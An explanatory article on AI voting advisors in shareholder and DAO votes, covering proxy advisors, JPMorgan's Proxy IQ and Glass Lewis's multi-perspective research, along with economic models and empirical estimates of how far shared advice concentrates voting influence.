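# AI voting advisors and the concentration of influence in shareholder and DAO votes

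## How votes are delegated, and where AI now advises

An AI voting advisor is an AI system that recommends how to vote, fills in a default vote or casts the vote itself. Investors have begun to use them for the annual meetings of public companies, where shareholders elect directors and vote on executive pay, mergers and shareholder proposals. AI voting advisors have also appeared in decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), whose token holders vote online on the organization's software and treasury.

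Shareholder and DAO votes are generally allocated by holdings rather than per person. A share usually carries one vote, as does a governance token in most DAOs, so someone who directs ten million of them has ten million votes. Most owners do not study the items on the ballot. They follow an advisor, delegate their votes or do not vote, as they did long before AI. AI may change who advises them and how many voters depend on the same source, perhaps without knowing it.

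### From the saver to the shareholder ballot

Suppose a teacher puts part of her salary into an index fund, which buys shares in every company on a list such as the S&P 500. She owns units of the fund, which owns the shares and holds the votes. The fund's board normally assigns the voting to the management company that runs the portfolio (in US law, the fund's investment adviser). The management company's stewardship team, which deals with the companies in the portfolio, writes and applies voting guidelines.

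Some weeks before its annual meeting, a company sets a record date, which determines who may vote, and publishes a proxy statement describing the items up for a vote. (A proxy is an authorization to vote on someone else's behalf; large investors rarely attend in person.) An asset manager may then turn to a proxy advisor, a firm that sells research and voting recommendations to investors. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, had around 97% of the market by 2024, according to figures cited by Banking Dive. The advisor's analysts read the proxy statement and apply a voting policy to it. A benchmark policy is the advisor's standard set of rules for all clients who use it. A custom policy contains rules for one client, though the advisor often still applies them.

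The manager's votes then go through a voting platform, software that lists upcoming meetings and shows a recommendation next to each item. The platform sends the manager's instructions through a chain of banks and other intermediaries to the tabulator, who counts the votes. ISS runs one such platform, ProxyExchange. ISS STOXX's *Proxy Voting Services* (2026) lists additional tools on the platform that reconcile voting with stock lending, publish an investor's voting record and compare meeting results with policy recommendations. A manager can also have its votes cast exactly as the advisor recommends without anyone reviewing the items, a practice known as robo-voting.

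Even the largest managers have little time for each proposal. BlackRock's stewardship team of more than 60 voted on 167,973 proposals in 2024, around 2,800 per person, according to the legal scholar Chen Wang in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The End of Unified Stewardship and the Rise of Fragmented Governance*. State Street's team of about 40 voted on more than 5,000 per person.

The teacher had no say in the fund's vote and probably does not know that it took place. The fund voted according to the manager's guidelines, the advisor's policy, or a platform setting that someone chose a year earlier.

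### From the token holder to automatic execution

A DAO's chain of delegation is shorter, and much of it is public. The organization runs on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out their instructions without an operator. Under a common design, a holder's 200 governance tokens carry no votes until he assigns their voting power to an address, either his own or a delegate's. A delegate is a person, firm or program that votes on behalf of token holders. If he chooses a delegate, the tokens stay in his wallet, and he can sell them or switch delegates at any time. Until he does, the delegate votes on every proposal with the holder's 200 tokens, along with perhaps two million from other people, without asking him.

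A proposal in such a DAO includes both text and the exact transactions to execute if it passes, such as a payment of 500,000 tokens from the treasury to a development team. The governance contract records everyone's voting power at a fixed moment (the counterpart of a company's record date), opens the vote for a few days and counts the votes. The proposal passes if more votes favor it than oppose it and turnout meets the quorum, the minimum participation needed for a vote to count. It then waits in a timelock, often for about two days, so that people who object can sell their tokens or raise the alarm. After that, anyone can send the command that makes the contract execute the transactions.

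Some DAOs hold the vote off the blockchain and trust a small group of key holders to carry out the result. When a DAO executes votes automatically, a bad decision is harder to reverse than at a company. At a company, directors and officers carry out shareholder votes, many shareholder proposals are only advisory, and a court can intervene. A treasury payment on a blockchain usually can't be reversed. If the delegates include AI programs, a proposal can go from submission to payment on votes that no human chose.

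### Recommending, setting a default, casting

When an AI system recommends a vote, a person still has to cast it. When it sets a default, the ballot it fills in is submitted unless a person changes it before the deadline. When it casts the vote itself, no person acts between its output and the count.

If a busy portfolio manager ignores a system's recommendation, no vote is cast, whereas if she ignores a default, the system's choice goes through. But a system's formal role can understate its influence. If an analyst accepts 2,800 recommendations a year after spending a few seconds on each, the system is formally an assistant but in practice close to an automatic voter. Outsiders can learn little from the fact that staff may override a system unless they also know how often staff do so.

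This kind of automation predates AI. Platforms can fill in ballots using fixed rules that need only a database, such as opposing any director who missed more than a quarter of the board's meetings. Language models extend the automation to questions that used to need a human reader, such as whether a pay plan suits the company's results or whether a climate proposal asks for more than the company already publishes. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026) covers both kinds of item. Some of its guidelines fix the vote in advance, and staff must use an override procedure to depart from them. The firm decides votes on executive pay, environmental and social proposals, mergers and contested elections case by case.

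### Four layers that voters can share

Two investors with separate AI voting tools may still share much of what produces their votes, because both tools may run on the same base model. This is a general-purpose model that an investor may rent from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Their votes may then reflect the same misreading of a pay table or the same leaning on a political proposal.

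The voting policy, or the prompt that contains it, sets what the model should favor. Two different models can return the same votes if both work from the same policy. The system also uses data such as proxy statements, directors' attendance records, pay comparisons and sustainability scores. One wrong figure in a vendor's database reaches every investor who buys from that vendor. The voting platform then submits the voting instructions, and its default settings, deadlines and outages affect all its users at once.

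Two investment managers might license the same base model and buy the same director data but write opposed policies on climate. They would split on climate proposals, but both would vote against a director whom the database wrongly lists as absent from half the meetings. This is a correlated error, a mistake that voters or models make on the same question more often than chance would produce, and the managers' opposed climate policies do nothing to prevent it.

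ISS STOXX, the group that includes ISS, already sells a service named Custom Lens. The client supplies its own voting policy and criteria, and ISS STOXX returns a research report with recommendations based on them. Clients could therefore receive different reports that all draw on ISS STOXX's governance data. ISS STOXX also sells research without recommendations, drawn from the same data, to investors who want to reach their own.

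### The shareholder systems in use

In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset-management arm told clients that it would stop using outside proxy advisors for votes at US companies and would use an in-house AI tool, Proxy IQ, instead. The tool would gather and analyze the firm's own data from more than 3,000 annual meetings, according to the memo quoted by Banking Dive. A spokesperson said the firm would finish switching in the first quarter. In the memo, JPMorgan called itself the first major investment firm to "fully eliminate any reliance" on proxy advisors in its US voting.

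Lawyers who follow the field disagree about how much of JPMorgan's voting Proxy IQ decides. The law firm Paul Weiss wrote that JPMorgan would rely on AI tools to research companies and make voting decisions. Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues (2026), in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*, describe a tool that manages the voting, analyzes data and gives recommendations to portfolio managers. According to *Will Curbs on Proxy Advisors Make Shareholder Votes Less Predictable?* (2026), a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the in-house stewardship team makes the decisions with AI assistance.

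JPMorgan's April 2026 guidelines fit the more modest descriptions of Proxy IQ's role. They make a human official, the proxy administrator, responsible for votes together with stewardship specialists and portfolio managers. The administrator reviews any departure from a prescribed guideline, refers it to a committee of senior officers if necessary, and decides which case-by-case items need a portfolio manager's judgment. Portfolio teams may also vote their clients' shares in opposite directions. On paper, then, Proxy IQ makes recommendations, and it may also fill in default votes where a prescribed guideline applies. The second role is a guess, because the chapter on the voting process doesn't mention Proxy IQ or AI. The chapter also doesn't give the share of votes in which staff depart from the tool's proposals, which would settle what role it plays in practice.

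"Fully eliminate" also needs qualifying, because under the same guidelines outside voting services still administer JPMorgan's instructions for every company. They may also make the voting decision, for example on shares that only certain index-tracking portfolios own, on holdings in other firms' US funds, and where JPMorgan has a conflict of interest. For one group of index strategies, JPMorgan hands over the voting entirely. J.P. Morgan Asset Management does not name these services in its account of the process, so it is unclear whether ISS or Glass Lewis is among them. When JPMorgan itself decides a vote, it receives no recommendation based on an outside service's policy, and for US companies its staff review only in-house research. JPMorgan has therefore broken with the proxy advisors mainly at the policy and data layers, and much less at the platform layer.

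At least on its stewardship team, JPMorgan added people rather than replacing them with the tool. The team grew by seven in 2025, to 31, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026), and the firm plans to build a stewardship platform into Spectrum, its in-house investment software. Even so, 3,000 US meetings come to nearly 100 per team member, and the team also covers the rest of the world. Portfolio managers and analysts share the work, and how much they take on will determine how much of the review is more than a formality.

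On January 28, 2026, Wells Fargo's wealth and investment management division launched what Wells Fargo (2026) called a proprietary proxy voting service. The service applies the division's own custom policy and runs on technology from Broadridge Financial Solutions, a company that processes votes for much of the US market. Broadridge also supplies data and research through its "custom policy engine", according to its executive Doug DeSchutter in the same release. The bank does not mention AI in the release, but Langston, Lu and colleagues, in *Five Ways AI Could Transform Coming Proxy Seasons*, count Wells Fargo among the firms that use AI to guide their votes. They may know something the bank has not published.

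The service covers only accounts in which Wells Fargo both chooses the investments and holds the authority to vote, so its reach is narrower than the division's $2.5 trillion in client assets suggests. Romanek's *Second Institutional Investor Stops Using Proxy Advisors* points out that it excludes the Wells Fargo mutual funds, which a separate company, Allspring Global Investments, manages and votes. The *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing one unnamed source, that Wells Fargo had also dropped ISS, but Reuters could not verify the report that day.

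In October 2025, amid growing political and regulatory pressure on proxy advisors in the United States, Glass Lewis (2025) announced that it would stop centering its research and recommendations on a single house policy. It would instead help all its clients, more than 1,300 investment managers and pension funds, vote by their own policies. It said most of them already used either a custom policy or a thematic one, which is ready-made for investors with a particular outlook. Its chief executive, Bob Mann, said one purpose of the change was "removing the perception of influence", which is a more limited aim than removing the influence itself. He credited AI with making customization on this scale practical.

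Glass Lewis now intends to issue four parallel research reports from September 2027, eight months later than first planned, according to Meridian Compensation Partners' *Glass Lewis Ending Benchmark Vote Recommendations Next Fall* (2026). Companies whose financial year follows the calendar will not see the new reports until spring 2028. Cooley's *Glass Lewis Outlines Coming “Multi-Perspective Research” Framework* explains that the benchmark policy stays in force for the 2027 proxy season, with limited revisions.

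Glass Lewis's four reports apply different standards. Business Fundamentals relaxes governance standards for companies with strong shareholder returns. Foundational Governance holds companies to core governance standards. Global Stewardship adds scrutiny of sustainability risks that are financially material now, and Sustainability Focused also covers risks that could become material later or across a whole portfolio. Glass Lewis promised clients a consultation paper, a survey and a comparison of the four before it settled the details, according to Goodwin's *Glass Lewis Announces Multi-Perspective Framework* (2026). It has dropped two perspectives it considered in 2025, one aligned with management and one for active owners.

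On September 23, 2026, Glass Lewis also completed a merger with Clarity AI, a company that sells sustainability data and AI analytics to financial institutions. *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre* (Dina, 2026) reports that the combined firm has more than 900 staff and will make Madrid its center for AI and data. The firm plans a single platform for investment analysis, sustainability data, governance research, engagement with companies and voting, tasks that investors now often handle in separate systems. An investor that used the whole platform would get its data, research and voting system from one supplier, even with a customized voting policy.

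ISS is keeping its benchmark policy and adding an AI service alongside it. The service, PolicySteward, is due in 2027 and will produce automated voting recommendations, research reports and written rationales (Ervine, 2026, *Proxy Advisors*). ISS plans to integrate it fully with ProxyExchange, so a client could receive a recommendation and submit the vote on the same system. Whether a person must approve each vote will presumably depend on the client's settings.

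In these statements and documents the firms are fairly open about policies and platforms and nearly silent about models:

| | JPMorgan (Proxy IQ) | Wells Fargo | Glass Lewis from September 2027 | ISS (PolicySteward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Undisclosed | Undisclosed whether there is one | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Voting policy | In-house guidelines, public | Own custom policy | The client's policy, with four research perspectives | Client can configure it |
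| Data and research | In-house for US votes | Broadridge supplies data and research | Glass Lewis and Clarity AI | ISS |
| Voting platform | Outside voting services administer instructions | Broadridge | Glass Lewis's own | ProxyExchange |
| Human review | Named roles and an override procedure; no override rate | No description | No description of which steps analysts keep | No description |

Two of these systems could run on the same base model, and neither their clients nor the companies whose directors stand for election could tell.

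### Where the influence goes

There is a reasonable case that all this spreads influence out. Wang argues on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that a few large managers and two proxy advisors no longer take roughly the same positions. BlackRock split its stewardship team in two in January 2025, and Vanguard followed in 2026. The big index managers have also introduced pass-through voting, which lets fund investors choose how the fund votes their part of its shares. Langston and colleagues expect AI to spread influence further by letting a manager write a separate policy for each fund. The "house vote", in which an institution votes all its shares the same way, would then become rarer.

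There is less evidence that choice leads to different votes. Investors in Vanguard's pass-through program hold about $9 billion of the roughly $3.3 trillion eligible. Meridian Compensation Partners, a consultancy, thinks Glass Lewis's four perspectives may have consistent policies on governance and executive pay and differ mainly on environmental and social questions. It expects US index funds and public pension funds to choose the Foundational Governance perspective. It predicts that this report will have "substantial" influence over pay votes and director elections, and that the other three will have limited or negligible influence. This is one consultancy's forecast, made before Glass Lewis had published the detailed guidelines. If it is right, much of the benchmark policy's influence will pass to Foundational Governance.

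Langston and colleagues expect AI to make voting policies less transparent, which is a separate concern from concentration. Anyone can read a benchmark policy, and a company that loses a vote can usually find the rule that counted against it. JPMorgan also publishes its guidelines, but it decides some items case by case, such as pay, mergers and contested elections. Published rules explain least about these decisions, which are also where an AI tool's weighing of the evidence would matter most. Langston and colleagues also expect companies and activist investors to argue less over a proposal's merits and more over the system's data sources, weights and assumptions.

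The number of investors that have left ISS or Glass Lewis does not show whether AI voting advisors spread influence out or concentrate it among fewer, less visible actors. An investor that replaces its proxy advisor with the same model, data feed and platform as its rivals may have joined a larger voting bloc than the one it left. This depends on how much the new systems have in common and how closely users follow their recommendations.

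## Why voters follow advice instead of deciding

How closely voters follow a recommendation depends a good deal on what it would cost them to form their own view. Studying a proposal takes time, and the gain from a better decision goes to all the owners, most of whom did none of the work. A voter who cares only about money should therefore study a proposal only if

(chance that her vote changes the result) × (gain to her own holding) > cost of studying it.

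### What one vote is worth

Suppose a company worth $10 billion is voting on a merger, and the right decision is worth $100 million more than the wrong one. A small shareholder owns $1,300 of the stock, or 0.13 millionths of the company. *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process* (Brav, Cain and Zytnick, 2021) found that to be the median stake among US investors who hold shares in their own accounts. A large fund owns 5%. Suppose also that a DAO with 100 million tokens, worth $5 each, is voting on whether to pay 500,000 tokens to a development team that will deliver nothing. One token holder has 200 tokens.

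| | Small shareholder | Large fund | Small token holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding | $1,300 | $500 million | $1,000 |
| Value at stake for all owners | $100 million | $100 million | $2.5 million |
| Gain to this holding | $13 | $5 million | $5 |
| Assumed chance of changing the result | 1 in a million | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected gain | about 0.001 cents | $100,000 | 0.005 cents |
| Assumed cost of study | $25 | $5,000 | $25 |

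The chances and costs are guesses, but they hardly matter for the two small holders. Even if the shareholder knew her vote would decide the merger, she would gain only $13, less than most people would want for half an hour of reading. The columnist Matt Levine (2026) writes in *The AI Will Vote the Shares* that an investor with a diversified portfolio faces hundreds of such votes a year, and that almost none of them matter to her economically.

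In this example, studying the merger is worth the cost for the fund's investors, but perhaps not for the company that manages the fund. If the manager charges 0.05% of assets a year, a $5 million gain adds $2,500 to its annual fees, and a 1-in-50 chance of that is worth $50 a year. Most proposals also matter far less than a merger. If the right decision were worth $1 million instead of $100 million, the investors' expected gain would drop to $1,000, less than the $5,000 cost of the analyst's time.

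Many funds vote anyway, partly for legal reasons. Since 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required investment advisers that vote for clients to do so in the clients' best interests. In a January 2026 speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, the SEC's investment management director, Brian Daly, said that many managers of computer-driven strategies keep voting because they think it "safer" than not voting, although SEC guidance leaves room to abstain. He said they often use a proxy advisor's default settings. Such a manager wants a vote it can defend, and following a well-known advisor's recommendation provides one with little effort.

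### How many holders vote

If money were the only motive, almost no small shareholder would vote at all. Brav and colleagues use a standard formula from political science that allows for other motives:

U = P·B − C + D

A voter takes part if U = PB − C + D is above zero. P is the chance that her vote changes the result, B is the benefit of winning, C is the cost of voting, and D is any satisfaction she gets from taking part.

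The data cover nearly all meetings of US public companies from 2015 to 2017 and 46 million retail accounts, of which 7 million voted at least once. Retail investors voted 32% of the shares they owned, but only 11% of accounts took part. Participation rose with account size, from 3% in the smallest fifth to 15% in the largest. It was also higher at special meetings, where more tends to be at stake, and lower when shareholders could not use their preferred voting method. These patterns fit the formula, and so does the finding that some people voted despite having almost no chance of affecting the result. This was especially common in counties with high turnout in political elections, which suggests that D is real.

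Retail turnout has since slipped to 28% of shares in the 2025 season, the lowest rate in nine years, according to Broadridge's *ProxyPulse* (2025), while institutions voted 76.6% of theirs. In 2026 retail investors owned 6 billion more shares than a year earlier and voted 2 billion more, Randall reports in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (2026). The increase in shares voted was about a third of the increase in shares owned, so the overall rate probably stayed close to 28%.

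When small holders don't vote, everyone else's votes count for more. Retail investors held 29% of the shares in Broadridge's 2025 data, but at these turnout rates they cast only about 13% of the votes. The law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, in *Shifting from Manual to Automatic* (2025), notes that low retail turnout amplifies the influence of both institutions and activist investors.

DAO figures are harder to compare because researchers count different things. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an average participation rate of around 6.3%, against 70% to 80% at traditional corporations. It is unclear whether the 6.3% is a share of holders or of tokens. *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) counts voting power and finds an average turnout of about 64% for a group of DAOs on the Internet Computer, a blockchain network. But holders there must lock their tokens to get votes, and the rate leaves out unlocked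 tokens. Holders can also set their locked tokens to follow another voter automatically, so much of the 64% may come from people who never read the proposal.

In many DAOs, most tokens cannot be used in a vote because their owners did not register them beforehand. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) looked at 36 DAOs that require registration and found that holders had registered more than half of the outstanding tokens in only four. At Goldfinch, a lending DAO that also checks identities, 0.43% of token holders had registered.

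### Defaults and standing instructions

Voters who do not want to study proposals can still have their votes cast according to a default that they or someone else chose. Daly said in his speech that many investment advisers make a proxy advisor's recommendations their default voting instructions. They can override a default, but he noted that doing so takes a lot of effort in any setting. By the calculation above, checking a default takes time and almost never changes the result of a vote, so the default usually stands.

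Defaults measurably affected shareholder votes long before AI. US brokers may vote on routine items, such as approving the auditor, for clients who send no instructions. Brav and colleagues cite Kastiel and Nili's finding that the share of votes not cast rises by ten percentage points when brokers lose this power.

In September 2025, SEC staff cleared an ExxonMobil program that relies on the same tendency. A retail shareholder who joins authorizes the company to vote her shares as the board recommends at every future meeting. She can apply the instruction to all items, or exclude contested director elections and any merger, acquisition or sale that needs shareholder approval, according to the law firm GableGotwals (2025). Joining is voluntary, and she can leave at no cost or override the instruction by voting at a particular meeting. A proxy normally covers one meeting, but this instruction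 continues indefinitely unless she leaves, according to Mondaq's *Exxon Mobil Introduces Investor Voting Program To Increase Retail Participation*. The idea dates back to at least 2010, when the SEC asked for views on "client directed voting," according to the law firm Skadden.

Such a program could move a lot of votes. Suppose retail investors own 30% of a company's shares and leave 72% of those unvoted. If holders of a quarter of the unvoted shares signed up, the board would gain the votes of an extra 5.4% of all the company's shares at each meeting. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Backs Exxon Plan to Allow Auto Vote For Retail Investors* (2025) describes the program as a threat to activists' influence for this reason. Supporters can fairly reply that these holders chose the arrangement and had almost no voice before. But the higher turnout would add very little information about the proposals, because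 every added vote follows the board's recommendation. An AI voting advisor that fills in a default ballot could raise turnout in the same way, but the added votes would follow the advisor's opinion instead of the board's.

### How good advice can make a vote worse

Malenko and Malenko (2019), in *Proxy Advisory Firms*, showed that even an honest and well-informed advisor can lead shareholders to worse decisions. In their model, an odd number of shareholders own one share each, and all of them want the company to be worth more. A proposal is equally likely to be good or bad. Passing a good one raises the value of each share by one unit, passing a bad one lowers it by the same amount, and rejecting either changes nothing. Each shareholder can pay for her own research, buy the advisor's recommendation, or vote uninformed, which amounts to flipping a coin.

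The working version, Malenko and Malenko (2016), includes an example with 35 shareholders. A shareholder's own research costs 1.5% of the unit at stake and gives the right answer 65% of the time. The advisor is right 75% of the time and has no conflicts of interest.

Start without the advisor. A shareholder's vote matters only if the other 34 split 17 to 17, so

value of research = (0.65 − 0.5) × chance of a 17–17 tie.

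The 0.15 is how much more likely a researched vote is to be right than a coin flip. A tie becomes less likely as more of the other shareholders do research, because informed shareholders tend to vote the same way. This lowers the value of research, so shareholders do more of it only until its value equals its cost. In the example, each shareholder does research with a probability of 44.5%. A typical vote is then right only 57% of the time, but the majority is right about 79% of the time because independent mistakes largely cancel out.

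If the advisor sells its recommendation for the same price as research, a shareholder can buy advice that is right 75% of the time or do research that is right 65% of the time. She sensibly prefers the advisor, and would even if it were only slightly more accurate than her own research. But all the shareholders reason this way, so nobody does research any more. About 22% of them buy the recommendation and the others flip coins. When the advisor is wrong, all the buyers are wrong together, and the majority is right only about 70% of the time. The vote has become less reliable even though the advisor is more accurate than any single shareholder.

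Each shareholder has made the best choice for herself, given what the others do. But her research would also benefit the other 34, and she has no reason to take that into account. If all 35 did research, the majority would be right about 97% of the time.

The outcome depends on the price of the recommendation. Above 2.5% of the unit at stake, nobody in the example buys it. Between about 1.6% and 2.5%, some shareholders can buy it while others do research, and when this happens the vote is less informed than without an advisor. Below about 1.6%, research stops, and the advisor has to be accurate enough to make up for the loss. An advisor that sets its fee to maximize profit has to be right more than 92% of the time to improve the vote, and if research costs half as much, even a perfect one doesn't improve it. The advisor earns the most by charging as much as it can without driving shareholders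 back to their own research, and at that price most of them buy nothing and vote uninformed.

### When advice helps

The advisor does this harm only if it crowds out research that shareholders would otherwise have done. Malenko and Malenko assume that some shareholders would have paid for research without the advisor, which is plausible for large institutions but much less plausible for the shareholder with $13 at stake. For voters like her, an imperfect recommendation replaces a random vote or no vote.

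The limited evidence supports this. *The real effects of proxy advisors on the firm* measures an advisor's influence by how often a company's shareholders have followed its advice in the past. More influence could raise a company's value when its shareholders were dispersed, but it neither raised nor lowered value when shareholders had their own reasons to do research. These results are favorable to proxy advisors but fit somewhat poorly with the crowding-out model, which predicts harm in the second group unless the advice is very accurate.

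Buechel, Mechtenberg and Wagner (2026), in *When do proxy advisors improve corporate decisions?*, instead model a vote in which the board also makes a recommendation and knows at least as much as any single shareholder. Without a proxy advisor, shareholders approve what the board proposes. Even if a shareholder's own research contradicted the board and her vote would break a tie, she would do best to trust the board, so she does no research. A proxy advisor gives her a second opinion. If it agrees with the board, she still has no reason to do research, but if the two disagree, the right choice is uncertain enough that some shareholders find research worthwhile. In this model, proxy advice therefore increases research, or at least doesn't reduce it.

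The two models differ mainly on timing. Malenko and Malenko's shareholders choose between research and advice at the same moment, while Buechel and colleagues let them see the advice first. Buechel and colleagues' version seems closer to what a diligent stewardship team does if it has time. They warn that rules that shorten the time between the recommendation and the vote would remove the benefit of seeing the advice first. Robo-voting also removes it, since nobody looks at the disagreement.

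### When the advice costs almost nothing

Daly suggested in his speech that an AI agent could soon read hundreds of proxy statements and recommend votes on them "pretty much, for free", though he added that people would need to review its output. In the crowding-out model, everyone follows the advice when it is nearly free, so the majority is right exactly as often as the advisor. In the example with 35 shareholders, a free AI advisor would improve on having no advisor only if it were right more than 79% of the time. The threshold is lower than the 92% for an advisor that maximizes profit because free advice reaches everyone. Nearly free advice therefore solves one of the model's two problems, too few shareholders buying advice, but worsens the other, too little independent research, because no one does any.

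But AI can also make a shareholder's own research cheaper. If the cost fell from 1.5% of the unit at stake to about 0.4%, all 35 shareholders in the example would do research, and the majority would choose correctly about 97% of the time. That accuracy depends on their mistakes being independent. If they all put the same question to the same base model with the same data, they would get nearly the same recommendation. They might not realize that they were following shared advice. In the theoretical model, people know whether they have done research or bought advice, but someone who spends ten minutes questioning a chatbot about a merger may reasonably feel that she has looked into it herself.

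Two opposite predictions follow. The optimistic one is that more people will vote, and on their own views. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose giving each fund investor an AI representative trained on her stated preferences. It could follow preferences that a short menu of voting policies can't express, such as support for climate proposals except in the industry where she works. They also hope it could eventually estimate how she would vote if she had time to study the question. Such an estimate would spare people almost all of the study, at least if they know what they value.

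The pessimistic prediction is that more people will follow one source. Fulay and colleagues themselves warn that investors might hand over all their decisions, lose interest, and in time become less able to judge the issues. This would be a loss because the retail investors who vote now are fairly independent. Brav and colleagues found that their votes follow proxy advisors' recommendations far less closely than institutions' votes do, and that this was as true of large retail investors as of small ones. Personalized AI representatives would preserve differences in values, but if they all ran on the same model, they would preserve fewer differences on questions of fact, such as whether a merger price is too low.

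There appears to be no direct evidence on which of these is happening. Fulay and colleagues offer a proposal and a research agenda but no trial. Retail turnout shows no surge through 2025. Vanguard (2026) reports that more than half a million investors took part in its voting-choice program in 2026, over six times as many as before, but they chose among ready-made voting policies, so they were choosing whom to follow. JPMorgan's stewardship team grew in the year before the firm announced Proxy IQ, which is weak evidence that one large institution is using AI to do more of its own research. To settle the question, researchers would need to know which voters use AI, what those voters did before (research, follow an advisor or not vote), and whether their votes have since become more alike.

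## How far proxy advisors move shareholder votes

Researchers have measured the influence of proxy advisors more closely than any other case of many voters following one source. Two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, dominate the market. ISS, the larger, has more than 3,000 clients worldwide, according to *Why all the Fuss about Proxy Advisors* (Lux, Choe and Terry, 2026). Glass Lewis had 42% of the US market by 2021, according to research cited in *Custom Proxy Voting Advice* (Hu, Malenko and Zytnick, 2024).

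Market share is a poor guide to influence. In *The Power of Proxy Advisors* (2010), Choi, Fisch and Kahan studied uncontested director elections in 2005 and 2006. Directors whom ISS opposed got 20 percentage points less support than those it backed, while the gap for Glass Lewis was only 6 points. The two firms often opposed different directors, and the correlation between their recommendations was 0.17, where 1 would mean they always agreed. They still disagree on some questions. In 2024, when the medical-device company AtriCure asked its shareholders to limit its officers' liability in lawsuits, ISS recommended voting for the proposal and Glass Lewis recommended voting against it.

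How far an advisor can shift a result depends on its following share, the fraction of votes cast that go whichever way it recommends. Researchers can't observe this share directly, and their estimates for ISS range from about 6% to 25%.

### Why a gap in support does not measure influence

If a company doubles its chief executive's pay in a year when its shares lose half their value, ISS will probably recommend voting against the pay package, and support will be low. But many investors would have opposed the package even without ISS. ISS defended itself with this argument in 2012, when it told European regulators that its policies rest on principles many investors share.

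Choi and colleagues give four reasons why investors' votes correlate with a proxy advisor's recommendations. Investors and the advisor may react to the same facts. Investors may rely on facts that the advisor collected but draw their own conclusions. They may have picked the advisor because they already agreed with its policy. Or they may simply follow its recommendation. Choi and colleagues count the recommendation as causing the vote only in the last case.

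That definition of an advisor's power is reasonable but too narrow for judging how much voters depend on a shared source. An investor who reads an advisor's report and then makes up her own mind will still repeat any factual error in it, as will every other reader.

### A cutoff that made some recommendations close to random

Malenko and Shen (2016), in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*, found a way to separate ISS's recommendation from the facts behind it. They studied say-on-pay votes, in which shareholders give a nonbinding verdict on executives' pay. In 2010 and 2011 ISS screened companies by total shareholder return, which is the change in the share price plus dividends. It compared each company's return over one year and over three years with the medians for its industry. Only if both were below the median did ISS examine the pay package in depth. The rule comes down to one number:

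M = the larger of (one-year return − industry median) and (three-year return − industry median).

A company with M below zero got the in-depth review. A company with M above zero usually got a favorable recommendation without one.

Comparing companies just below zero with companies just above it is a regression-discontinuity design. The two groups have nearly the same performance, and which side a company lands on is mostly luck, because it depends on share prices on one particular day and on the returns of all the other companies in the industry. Investors had no reason to treat the two groups differently, but the in-depth review made a negative recommendation much more likely, so any sudden drop in support at the cutoff should come from ISS.

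In Malenko and Shen's graphs, the chance of a negative recommendation is about 20 percentage points higher just below the cutoff, and average support is about 5 points lower. Picture 100 companies just below it. About 20 of them got a negative recommendation that they would have escaped with slightly better returns. The other 80 got the same recommendation either way, so their support should not have changed. For the average of all 100 to fall by 5 points, those 20 companies must have lost 25 points each:

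effect of a negative recommendation = −5 points ÷ 0.20 = −25 points.

The formal estimate uses 403 votes at companies within 5 points of the cutoff. The chance of a negative recommendation rises from 10% to 25% at the cutoff. The estimated effect of a negative recommendation on support is again about 25 points, so ISS's following share on these votes was about a quarter.

Investors might have used the same cutoff themselves, so Malenko and Shen also examined director elections at the same companies, where the same shareholders voted on the same day but ISS did not apply the rule. Support did not drop at the cutoff in those elections, or in say-on-pay votes in 2012, after ISS had abandoned the rule. They also found no sign that companies had adjusted their returns to get above the cutoff, and no jump in Glass Lewis's recommendations there.

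The estimate is less precise than the round number makes it look, because with only 403 votes the cutoff predicts ISS's recommendations weakly (an F-statistic of about 4.5, against a rule of thumb of 10). Wider samples pass that test and give similar results. The estimate also covers only say-on-pay votes at companies near the cutoff, mostly in 2011, the first year US companies had to hold such votes. The simple correlation between ISS's advice and support stayed at 28 to 29 points in 2013 and 2014, so the effect may have lasted, but nobody could repeat the cutoff test.

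ISS's influence also depended on how concentrated a company's institutional ownership was. In Malenko and Shen's sample, a negative recommendation lowered support by 41 percentage points in the half of companies with more dispersed ownership and by 21 points in the other half. This is the expected pattern if investors with smaller stakes have less reason to research votes themselves. But ownership is not random, so other differences between the companies could explain part of the gap.

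### Why an earlier study found much less

Choi and colleagues started with the raw gap of 20 points and tried to subtract the part that ISS did not cause. They first controlled for factors that investors might care about regardless of ISS's advice, such as a director's attendance, the company's returns and whether the board had ignored a successful shareholder proposal. This reduced the gap to 13.1 points for the median director.

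They then used individual investors as a comparison group. Individuals rarely saw ISS's recommendations, so if their support also fell when ISS opposed a director, they must have been reacting to something else. By this estimate a negative recommendation went with a 17.7-point drop in support among institutions and a 7-point drop among individuals. Choi and colleagues attributed the difference to ISS. Institutions held 60% of the shares, so

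(17.7 − 7.0) × 0.60 = 6.4 points.

Allowing for uncertainty, they concluded that ISS shifts 6% to 10% of votes.

This calculation assumes that institutions would have voted like individuals if they had not followed ISS. Choi and colleagues suspected that their figure was still too high, partly because brokers automatically cast many of the "individual" votes for management. But they had to infer individual votes from how support varied with a company's ownership. Brav and colleagues later used actual account records for a wider range of proposals, and found that ISS's opposition to management was associated with a drop in support of only about 2 points among retail investors. Replacing 7 with 2 in the formula raises the result to about 9.5 points, still far below 25.

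Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the kind of vote. Investors have strong reasons of their own to back or oppose a director, while judging a pay package takes specialist work. The raw gaps fit this explanation, as they tend to be smaller for directors than for pay. However, Malenko and Shen cite a study by Bach and Metzger that used a different method on director recommendations and also arrived at 25 points.

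Choi and colleagues' estimate of 13.1 points, and the 6.4 they derived from it, apply to a director of middling popularity. In their model, the same negative recommendation lowers support for a very popular director by 7 points and for a very unpopular one by 25, because a candidate whom almost everyone supports has few wavering voters to lose. The directors and pay packages that ISS opposes often start out less popular than the director in the middle.

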